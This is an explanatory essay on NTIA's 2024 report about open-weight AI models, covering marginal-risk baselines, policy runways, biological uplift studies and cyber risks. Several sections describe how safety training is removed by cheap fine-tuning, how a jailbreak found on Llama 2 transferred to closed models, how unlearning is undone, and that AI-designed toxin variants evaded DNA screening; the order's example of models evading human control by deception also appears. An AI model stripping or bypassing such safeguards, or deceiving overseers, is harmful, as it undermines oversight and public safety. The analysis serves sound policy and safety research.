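# The NTIA's 2024 assessment of the risks of open model weights

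## What the report was asked and how it defined marginal risk

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is a report to the US President on AI models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published it on 30 July 2024. The agency had to set out the dangers and benefits of such models and advise on whether the government should restrict their release.

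An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model does roughly what its developer wants. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and takes users' requests through a website or programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model puts the weights up for download.

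NTIA, which called these "open foundation models", drew out three consequences. Users can retrain the model for purposes its developer never planned. The developer loses sight and control of what they do with it. And they can run it on their own machines without sending data to anybody, which suits a hospital as well as it suits a criminal. (Open-weight does not mean open source. Most developers who release weights hold back the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.)

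President Biden requested the report in section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110*, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order called for a public consultation, followed by a report on the risks, benefits and implications of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, with policy recommendations. It defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, applies across a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. A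 model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

NTIA opened its consultation with a notice in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to comment. It received 332 comments, held two public events and drew on the existing literature. It ran no experiments, so the report is thin on topics that had been little researched by early 2024. The report still has a wide scope, including the benefits of openness and the use of open models by rival states.

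NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were appropriate at that time or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict releases for now, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting them later. It also declined to say whether open models' marginal risks outweigh their marginal benefits overall, because the models were changing too fast.

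Advocates of openness mostly focused on the first half. In New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute praised the agency for its focus on marginal risk. Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said NTIA had correctly concluded that many of the supposed justifications for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. His point is fair but incomplete, because NTIA had found that the risks were largely unmeasured, and they may turn out to be large.

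### Three comparisons

Everything in the verdict hangs on the word "marginal". NTIA defined marginal risks as those that open weights add, compared with closed models or with other technologies, and it applied the same definition to benefits. To count, a risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight dual-use foundation models than for closed ones. A danger that arises equally from both does not count.
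2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for everything outside that definition. "Everything" takes in search engines and other non-AI tools, and also AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above the ones already out. NTIA tied this condition mainly to decisions about restricting weights, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

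An invented example, numbers included, shows how these work together. A developer plans to release a 40-billion-parameter model, and a laboratory asks groups of 100 novices to break into a mock company network. Five succeed with only a search engine, and 6 succeed with a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten succeed with the best closed model, whose safeguards block most of the useful requests. Thirty succeed with the new model after someone removes its refusals.

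So the new model adds 20 successes over the closed one, 25 over the search engine and 24 over the small model. It easily passes the first two conditions. But 25 novices succeed with an open-weight model that another developer released last year, and the new model adds only 5 to that. Under NTIA's test, an official deciding whether to block the new model would weigh 5 extra break-ins rather than 25.

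This makes sense because blocking the new model would not prevent the 25 break-ins associated with last year's model, which would still be available. NTIA also wanted to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than those for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

### Where the test came from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the framework behind the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published the day after NTIA opened its consultation. They complained that people were arguing about the dangers of open models without stating a point of comparison. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen is less alarming than it sounds, because the same facts are on the internet.

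Their framework has six steps, borrowed in part from the way security engineers model threats. The analyst:

1. names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describes the risk that exists without open models;
3. describes the defences that exist without them;
4. looks for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences;
5. asks how easily society could defend against the addition;
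6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

How much risk a model adds depends partly on existing defences. If e-mail filters catch machine-written phishing as well as they catch phishing written by people, a model that writes phishing e-mails adds less risk than one would expect from its fluency.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the six were not necessarily wrong, but could not by themselves show that open models increase risk. They also applied the framework to two cases, and judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for digitally altered sexual images of real people, against which there are few good defences. Kapoor and colleagues did not think the framework could settle whether to release a model, because it has no way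 of weighing risks against benefits and does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

NTIA kept the comparisons from Kapoor and colleagues' framework but dropped some of the other steps. Its three conditions don't consider existing or new defences, though it took up remedies further downstream in its recommendations. Kapoor and colleagues had allowed comparison with closed models, older technologies "or other relevant reference points", and NTIA added a specific comparison with open models already released.

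The commenters liked the general idea, and NTIA quoted more than a dozen who supported it in an endnote to its *Background* chapter. Meta, which releases open-weight models, wanted a "marginal risk analysis" against closed models and pre-existing technologies. Microsoft asked for assessments of the marginal risk of open weights "compared to existing systems". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted comparisons with closed models, the internet, and smaller models whose spread would be much harder to control.

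Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology did not name earlier open releases as a baseline, and Microsoft's "existing systems" may or may not include them. The broad agreement NTIA reported therefore applies much more clearly to comparisons with closed models and older technology than to comparisons with earlier open releases. The endorsements were also not wholly independent of the paper. Its 25 authors included people at Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology, writing in their own names, and Bommasani and others filed their own comment.

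### The baseline moves

The main objection to comparing a model with earlier releases is that small increases can add up. In the invented case, if the official allows the new model, the baseline becomes 30. The next model, at 35, again adds only 5. Ten releases after the baseline reaches 30, 80 novices in 100 can break into the network, though no single release has added more than 5. In general, if officials tolerate any increase up to *e*, then *n* releases can add as much as *n* × *e*, and the test sets no limit on *n*.

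The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this as a "boiling frog" problem. It proposed first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then judging each marginal increase against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further on open weights. It argues that making each open release depend on a comparison with the last one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", because developers cannot withdraw an open model if the judgment proves mistaken, while providers can quickly withdraw a closed one.

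*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a developer can always shrink its marginal risk by moving at the same speed in smaller steps. It also points out that the increments add up across developers, so ten companies that each add 1% a month add 10% between them. One reader replied with some deliberately crude arithmetic about superintelligent AI. If each developer has an 80% chance of building it and only a 10% chance of having made it safe, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the risk was already so high. Neither the post nor the reply is about open weights as such, but the arithmetic carries over, because a new model's marginal risk looks smaller when the models already in circulation are more dangerous.

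NTIA anticipated part of the objection, warning that its test did not mean it was "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems existed. It also said that the risks of both open and closed models needed to be managed.

That caveat is consistent with the comparison against earlier releases if the caveat is meant to help developers decide whether a release is wise, and the comparison is meant to help the government decide whether a ban would achieve anything. A ban on the 30-novice model would achieve little while the 25-novice model is already on thousands of hard drives. But NTIA also used its conditions to determine what counts as a marginal risk, and it advised the government to consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Under that test, an unsafe model that merely matches its predecessor is unwise to release but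 never gives the government a reason to restrict it, so the caveat has no practical effect. Thresholds fixed in advance could have given it one, and NTIA did recommend thresholds for each risk, but it left later officials to choose them.

Later writers have mostly kept the concept of marginal risk but argued about which baseline to use. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) called the approach sensible in general and easier than measuring absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. It has precedents, including a European transport principle that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues worried about measuring risk against competitors' models, a practice they found in the safety policies of at least six AI companies.

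Williams and colleagues argued that even a model that only matches a rival model can add misuse risk unless certain conditions hold. Among other things, bad actors must already know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They thought the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. They were writing about companies that relax their safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to models released for download. A famous developer's release will reach people who had never heard of last year's obscure model, so the "5" in the invented case may be too low.

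The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, called the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer if others press on with weaker safeguards, while moving ones could allow "risk creep". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more favorable to marginal risk. It treats the added risk as minimal where an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, and it reserves the heaviest testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. This baseline also moves as closed models improve. Open models have consistently trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so few releases would ever receive the heaviest testing, however dangerous they became. Both works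 also acknowledge that little has been measured. Most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, and it remains unclear how much risk open weights add to that of closed ones.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests a way to address this problem by separating two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and stays fixed. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. NTIA's test contains something of each, since it compares open models with both search engines and earlier open models. Officials could use the increase over the search engine (25 break-ins) to judge how bad things have become, and the increase over the last release (5) to judge how much a ban could still prevent. Whenever restriction is being considered,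 NTIA's test uses the second figure in place of the first.

### The size threshold

The test also inherits a weakness from the order's definition, which left models with fewer than 10 billion parameters outside the report's formal scope. NTIA plainly distrusted that threshold. Many capable open models were already below it, including image generators that people use to make sexual abuse imagery, and better training keeps making small models more capable. NTIA's example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that did not exist when Biden signed the order. It beat Meta's older and far larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, even though only the larger model could fall under the order's definition.

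NTIA proposed that officials look at ten factors, including parameter count, the computing power used in training, the training data, how many people use the model, and its measured performance on particular tasks. It cited the threshold's limits as one reason for recommending monitoring over a fixed rule.

The threshold causes a second problem, which NTIA did not discuss. Models below the threshold are part of the baseline for models above it. If a new 8-billion-parameter model lets 28 novices get into the mock network, where the old small model let in 6, the 40-billion-parameter model still lets in 30. Its marginal risk falls from 24 additional novices to 2, even though the network is no safer.

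## Removable safeguards, irreversible release and late evidence

Before discussing particular weapons and crimes, NTIA argued that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that proof of danger tends to emerge after publication, when a restriction can no longer do much. Both arguments apply to open models of any size.

### Control after release

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some of them into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and place others around it, such as filters that catch prohibited text before the user sees it. NTIA's argument about them has three premises:

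1. People who hold the weights can strip out safeguards more easily than people who use a closed model.
2. Providers of closed models have countermeasures, which do not reliably work on open models.
3. The developer of an open-weight model can neither watch what people do with it nor take it back.

The usual way to strip safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without harming its performance, as NTIA noted in an endnote. Once one person has done this, they can share the stripped model with everyone else. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia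 AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too, as NTIA conceded. Users "jailbreak" the models by wording requests to avoid refusals, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the programming interface. But a provider can check what customers send, mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can also fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it. Closed models would therefore still be easier to repair even if jailbreaking became as easy as fine-tuning.

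NTIA also pointed out that open models can help people attack closed ones. A jailbreak that researchers found for Llama 2 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The marginal-risk test handles this effect poorly. If an open release makes closed models easier to abuse, the baseline risk from closed models rises, so the open model appears to add less risk even though total harm has grown.

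NTIA observed that people who have downloaded weights can keep sharing them after a website takes them down. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. But NTIA acknowledged that large or heavily used models often run in commercial data centres, where legal tools such as takedown requests have more force.

That qualification matters more now than it did in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of a good laptop. Concordia AI and Z.AI concluded that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Still, a takedown works only if the data centre's operator knows what a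 customer is running and is subject to a court that will order the operator to stop it. Takedowns also do little about smaller models, which keep improving.

OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA replied that the hackers had been using closed models, which suggested that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

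I think the reply is weaker than it looks. OpenAI could only catch hackers who used its own models, and Meta could not have detected anyone running Llama 2 on a private server, so we can't tell from this case which kind of model hackers prefer. OpenAI's models were also among the best at the time, and the hackers may have accepted surveillance to get that quality. They would have less reason to accept it if a free download were nearly as good.

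### Safeguards that survive release

The first premise would fail if developers could build safeguards that stay in place. NTIA said developers might weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release, but that there was "limited technical understanding" of how well different safeguards work. The research it cited was partly about "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning hides hazardous knowledge more than it removes it, and researchers have since undone the effects of the best methods with a little further training.

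Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has done better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final stage to keep the flagged documents it judged harmless. The team then tested the models on safe questions about related biology, as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

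The filtered models did badly on those questions but no worse than before on unrelated ones. The team then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

The models could still use the missing facts when O'Brien and colleagues put them in the prompt, as a search tool might. A second kind of safeguard helped with this weakness, but no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied facts.

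These models were also small, well short of the state of the art, and the work covered only one subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models trained on proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made those models worse at virus-related tasks in particular, and the effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers cannot always tell what to filter, because research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

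NTIA's first premise has held up fairly well. It may also matter more now, since Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models.

Developers can also change how they release a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel proposed tiers of access in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), with wider release only for models that developers have shown to be safe. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026, letting vetted security partners test the model first, then opening access more widely, and publishing the weights last.

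NTIA had also described staged release, and quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Commercial schedules can be shorter. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the model, offered it through its programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which left twelve days in which the company could still have decided to withhold them.

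### Evidence that comes too late

NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their results provide a baseline but offer little information about what a future model will add. Restrictions work best before release, so the evidence that would justify blocking a model may appear only once blocking it is pointless. NTIA warned that this could continue unless research and monitoring changed.

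NTIA proposed monitoring closed models. They usually acquire new abilities first, so testing today's best closed model gives some idea of what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called such measures "leading indicators". For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of responses to consider when an indicator crossed its threshold. The "policymaking runway" is the time officials have to act between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones.

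An open model may soon lose its safeguards, so a fair forecast of its risks requires testing a closed model with its safeguards off. The public version of a closed model has them on, so testers generally need the developer's help. NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of certain closed models and, where it had the authority, require them. It also expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to conduct tests. But it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

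NTIA added that a ban would cut off evidence, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about the technology from open releases. This is partly right, since outsiders need weights for some research, such as testing whether safeguards survive retraining. But a ban on new releases would leave existing open models available for study and closed models available as leading indicators. Vetted researchers could also have access to unreleased weights, as NTIA described. The main loss would be knowledge of how the public uses the newest open models, which can only be gained by letting people use them, including in harmful ways.

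### The length of the runway

NTIA had asked commenters how far open models were behind closed ones, and put their conflicting answers in an endnote. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated 1.5 years. The company Unlearn.AI thought open models took 6 to 12 months to match OpenAI's. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the lag had fallen from about 28 months to between 8 and 10. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible because there were too many variables.

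Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives much shorter figures. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the release's score on an index of general ability.

| Open-weight model | Release | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
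| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, and a closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. This is the source of the claim that open models are about three months behind. The figure was 64 days when the weights came out and had grown by a day each day since. The 64 is closer to what NTIA meant by a runway, which ends when the open model appears. (Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka noted. An official with access to those would have a longer runway.)

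Much of the apparent drop in the lag between closed and open models, from 18 months to two or three, probably comes from how people measure it. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, the month NTIA published its report, and the lags since then have gone up and down without an obvious trend.

Other results support this. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, compares scores on 17 tests and estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests. The longer estimate may be more realistic because developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

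Later evidence has also cast doubt on some of the 2024 estimates. Stability AI told NTIA that Meta's Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. In a 2026 retrospective, the research firm SemiAnalysis scored Llama 2 at 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on a combined measure, and found that open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B.

Even the longer estimates leave a government little time. NTIA took nine months from President Biden's order to publish its report, which imposed no restrictions. A 64-day period that began with the order would have ended nearly eight weeks before NTIA asked the public for comments. Officials would need to have their thresholds and responses ready before the warning came.

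### The weapon matrix

An appendix to NTIA's report illustrates how officials might prepare. It imagines that AI models let more people build some unspecified weapon. Officials rate how much expertise a person needs to build it with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get, then look up the options in a grid:

| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
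|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Option 0 is to do nothing. Option 1 is to restrict both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. Option 2 is to restrict specific materials. Option 3 is to put security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain kinds of data.

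If the best model can guide only someone with a specialised doctorate, and that person buys from specialist suppliers that face no legal restrictions, the grid's suggested response is to restrict the materials. If the next model can guide someone with a specialised master's degree, the suggested response is to restrict either models or materials, which is the example NTIA gave. If the government then regulates the suppliers heavily, the suggested response is to do nothing.

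NTIA offered the grid to illustrate how a decision might work, not to propose these thresholds or measures, and the responsible agency could decline every option in a cell. The grid does not distinguish open from closed models or weigh benefits, so it is not enough to decide whether a restriction on open weights is justified. It does suggest that the less warning officials expect, the more they should prefer controls on materials, because these still work after a model's release, when it is too late to restrict its weights.

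### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked the order less than six months after NTIA reported. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for developing or deploying open-weight models. Developers did have voluntary guidelines on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* the same month. It encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release weights. But it kept some of the testing by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks. CAISI had been the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June.

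That September, CAISI compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on capability and security. This overlaps with the comparison of open and closed models that NTIA had wanted, although CAISI mainly wanted to compare Chinese models with American ones. In March 2026, NIST, which includes CAISI, published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment.

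Some of the evidence-gathering went ahead, and private researchers such as Raschka and Epoch AI now estimate how much warning officials will get. But officials have no agreed point at which to act on that warning. In late 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody had yet spelled out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

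## Weapons and cyber attacks

NTIA examined two dangers to public safety at length. Open weights might help people without expertise obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they might help attackers break into computers. NTIA called the marginal risk unclear in both cases. But in one sentence about weapons, it asserted that existing models added nothing to what was already available on the internet.

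### Two routes to a weapon

NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might raise the CBRN risk. First, someone who cannot build an advanced model, or cannot bypass a closed model's safeguards, could download an open one and retrain it on specialist data. Second, people can share modified models, along with instructions for misusing them, without the developer knowing.

These reasons need different evidence. Access matters if an ordinary user gets useful help from the model. Distribution could matter even if only one skilled group can retrain the model for the purpose, because everyone else can copy the result.

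The risk also depends on the type of model. NTIA thought that language models mostly relay information that is already public, although they can also act as a chemistry expert or laboratory assistant. Biological design tools, which help scientists understand or design things like proteins and DNA, may produce new information. Few of these tools were large enough in 2024 to meet the order's definition, but NTIA thought capable ones of any size belonged in the discussion.

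Evo is a DNA model with public weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center used this example to argue that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final" once the weights are public. It did not allege that the fine-tuning had caused any harm.

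Later work supports NTIA's concern about design tools. According to *Bioweapons*, an unsigned wiki article, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein design tools could produce variants of toxins that evaded much of the commercial screening of DNA orders, until the screeners patched their systems. This is a problem for the weapon matrix, which relies heavily on controlling materials.

NTIA doubted that information was the main obstacle to building a weapon. Someone with a design still needs a motive, and the materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make the agent. Consistent with this, Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. However, if a lack of laboratory skill is what stops people, a model that coaches them through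 laboratory work could be more dangerous than one that provides facts.

### The claim of no uplift

"Uplift" is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with a stated alternative such as web search. NTIA wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on CBRN tasks beyond what is on the internet.

The endnote to this sentence cites no supporting study. It gives a "counterpoint", Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and links to a company blog post. NTIA had written slightly earlier that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with that from closed models and search engines, and it went on to warn that past evaluations might not cover all the available models. If the comparison was unclear, NTIA could not have known that no model offered uplift.

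The nearest thing to evidence is a study that the research organisation RAND published in January 2024 and NTIA cited in several nearby endnotes. In it, Mouton and colleagues examined whether language models from summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack.

Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model labeled A, and one had the internet and a language model labeled B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

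Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* into a "viability" score, √(*B* × *O*). This penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
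| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored slightly lower on average, by 0.22 points. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Who was on the team seems to have mattered more than the model. Three extra teams worked on scenario 3 with a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of any team, though it skipped the formal review that had lowered other teams' scores by about half a point. Mouton and colleagues credited its success to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model.

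This was a careful experiment, but it can't support NTIA's sentence. With so few teams, it could detect only differences of about one point or more. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

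The models also had their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to Google. Someone using an open model with the refusals removed would not have that problem, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. They also did not compare open models with closed ones. Their experiment is relevant to NTIA's second condition, the comparison with other technology, but provides little evidence on the other two.

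NTIA's *Public Safety*, the web version of the chapter, cites the study by Mouton and colleagues to support the point that making a weapon takes expertise and laboratory equipment. They expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning, but they tested only the planning.

OpenAI ran its own experiment on GPT-4. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that OpenAI and RAND had both concluded that a chatbot gave people no advantage in planning to misuse biology. Critics objected that OpenAI's study had recorded a small improvement, which the company discounted because it was not statistically significant. The objection has some merit, since small studies often miss small effects.

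Two early experiments had found no clear uplift in planning biological attacks, and NTIA could fairly have said that. But neither experiment covered chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or biological design tools, so NTIA's phrase "no current models" was far too broad.

### Biological risk since 2024

NTIA warned that models with much better multi-step reasoning might be more dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained for that kind of reasoning, came out six months later.

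By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a High model is one that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic activated stronger protections for its closed model Claude Opus 4 the same year because of biological concerns, according to *Bioweapons*. These decisions are evidence that the companies took the risk seriously, but a company can apply safeguards as a precaution without proving that its model provides such help.

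In a much gloomier RAND assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They based this on examples of what models could do. Mouton and colleagues had wanted to avoid such evidence, because a troubling answer may add nothing to what a user could find elsewhere. The two RAND publications therefore disagree partly because models had improved and partly because the publications use different standards of proof. By August 2026, another RAND report had described AI-enabled bioweapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and set out nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

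In July 2024, the month NTIA reported, Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, 2024). Help with these tasks is closer to the obstacle NTIA had in mind than help with a written plan.

The evidence above concerns what models can do in absolute terms. To find out how much risk open weights add, researchers have to compare an open model with its rivals, as OpenAI did before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025.

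Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and could retrain a model but not build one from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it on biology and on using a web browser.

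The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was about level with o3 on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models, but not significantly. OpenAI, which had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, released gpt-oss.

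This is much closer to NTIA's test than the RAND experiment, since it compares an open model with both closed and earlier open ones. But each comparison has a bias:

- The researchers retrained gpt-oss and left the rival open models as they were. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those rivals than it really was.
- They used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking. If o3's real safeguards work, an attacker gets less from o3 than this assumes, and gpt-oss adds more.

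They were also testing their own employer's product, and they used mostly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ability. They shared the "boiling frog" worry that small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

Open models may by now have matched the closed system that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology in July 2025. The longest recent estimate of the general lag between open and closed models is 8 to 10 months, so if biology follows general ability, open models reached about that level by around the middle of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and it would not prove that novices can use those models to make a weapon. But it does mean that NTIA's claim of no uplift, which had very little evidence behind it even in 2024, is no longer reliable.

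### Cyber attacks as NTIA saw them

The NTIA said attackers might use open models to deceive people with phishing emails or cloned voices, find and exploit software flaws, write malware, or attack other AI models. It thought the first use, known as social engineering, might add the most to attackers' abilities in the near term.

NTIA took this ranking from a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Language models were already good at writing plausible e-mails, but finding and exploiting flaws still depended on human experts. The NCSC expected any limited uplift there to go to attackers "that are already capable". It also saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, time and money would matter less as better models spread. NTIA left this qualification in an endnote.

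NTIA suspected that open models would do more to continue a trend of attack tools becoming easier to obtain than to transform cybersecurity. The trend was already years old, and some tools, such as Metasploit, were free. Citing Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA argued that hackers with working methods might not want to spend time rebuilding them around a language model. But it said open models could increase the number of attacks until law enforcement could not keep up.

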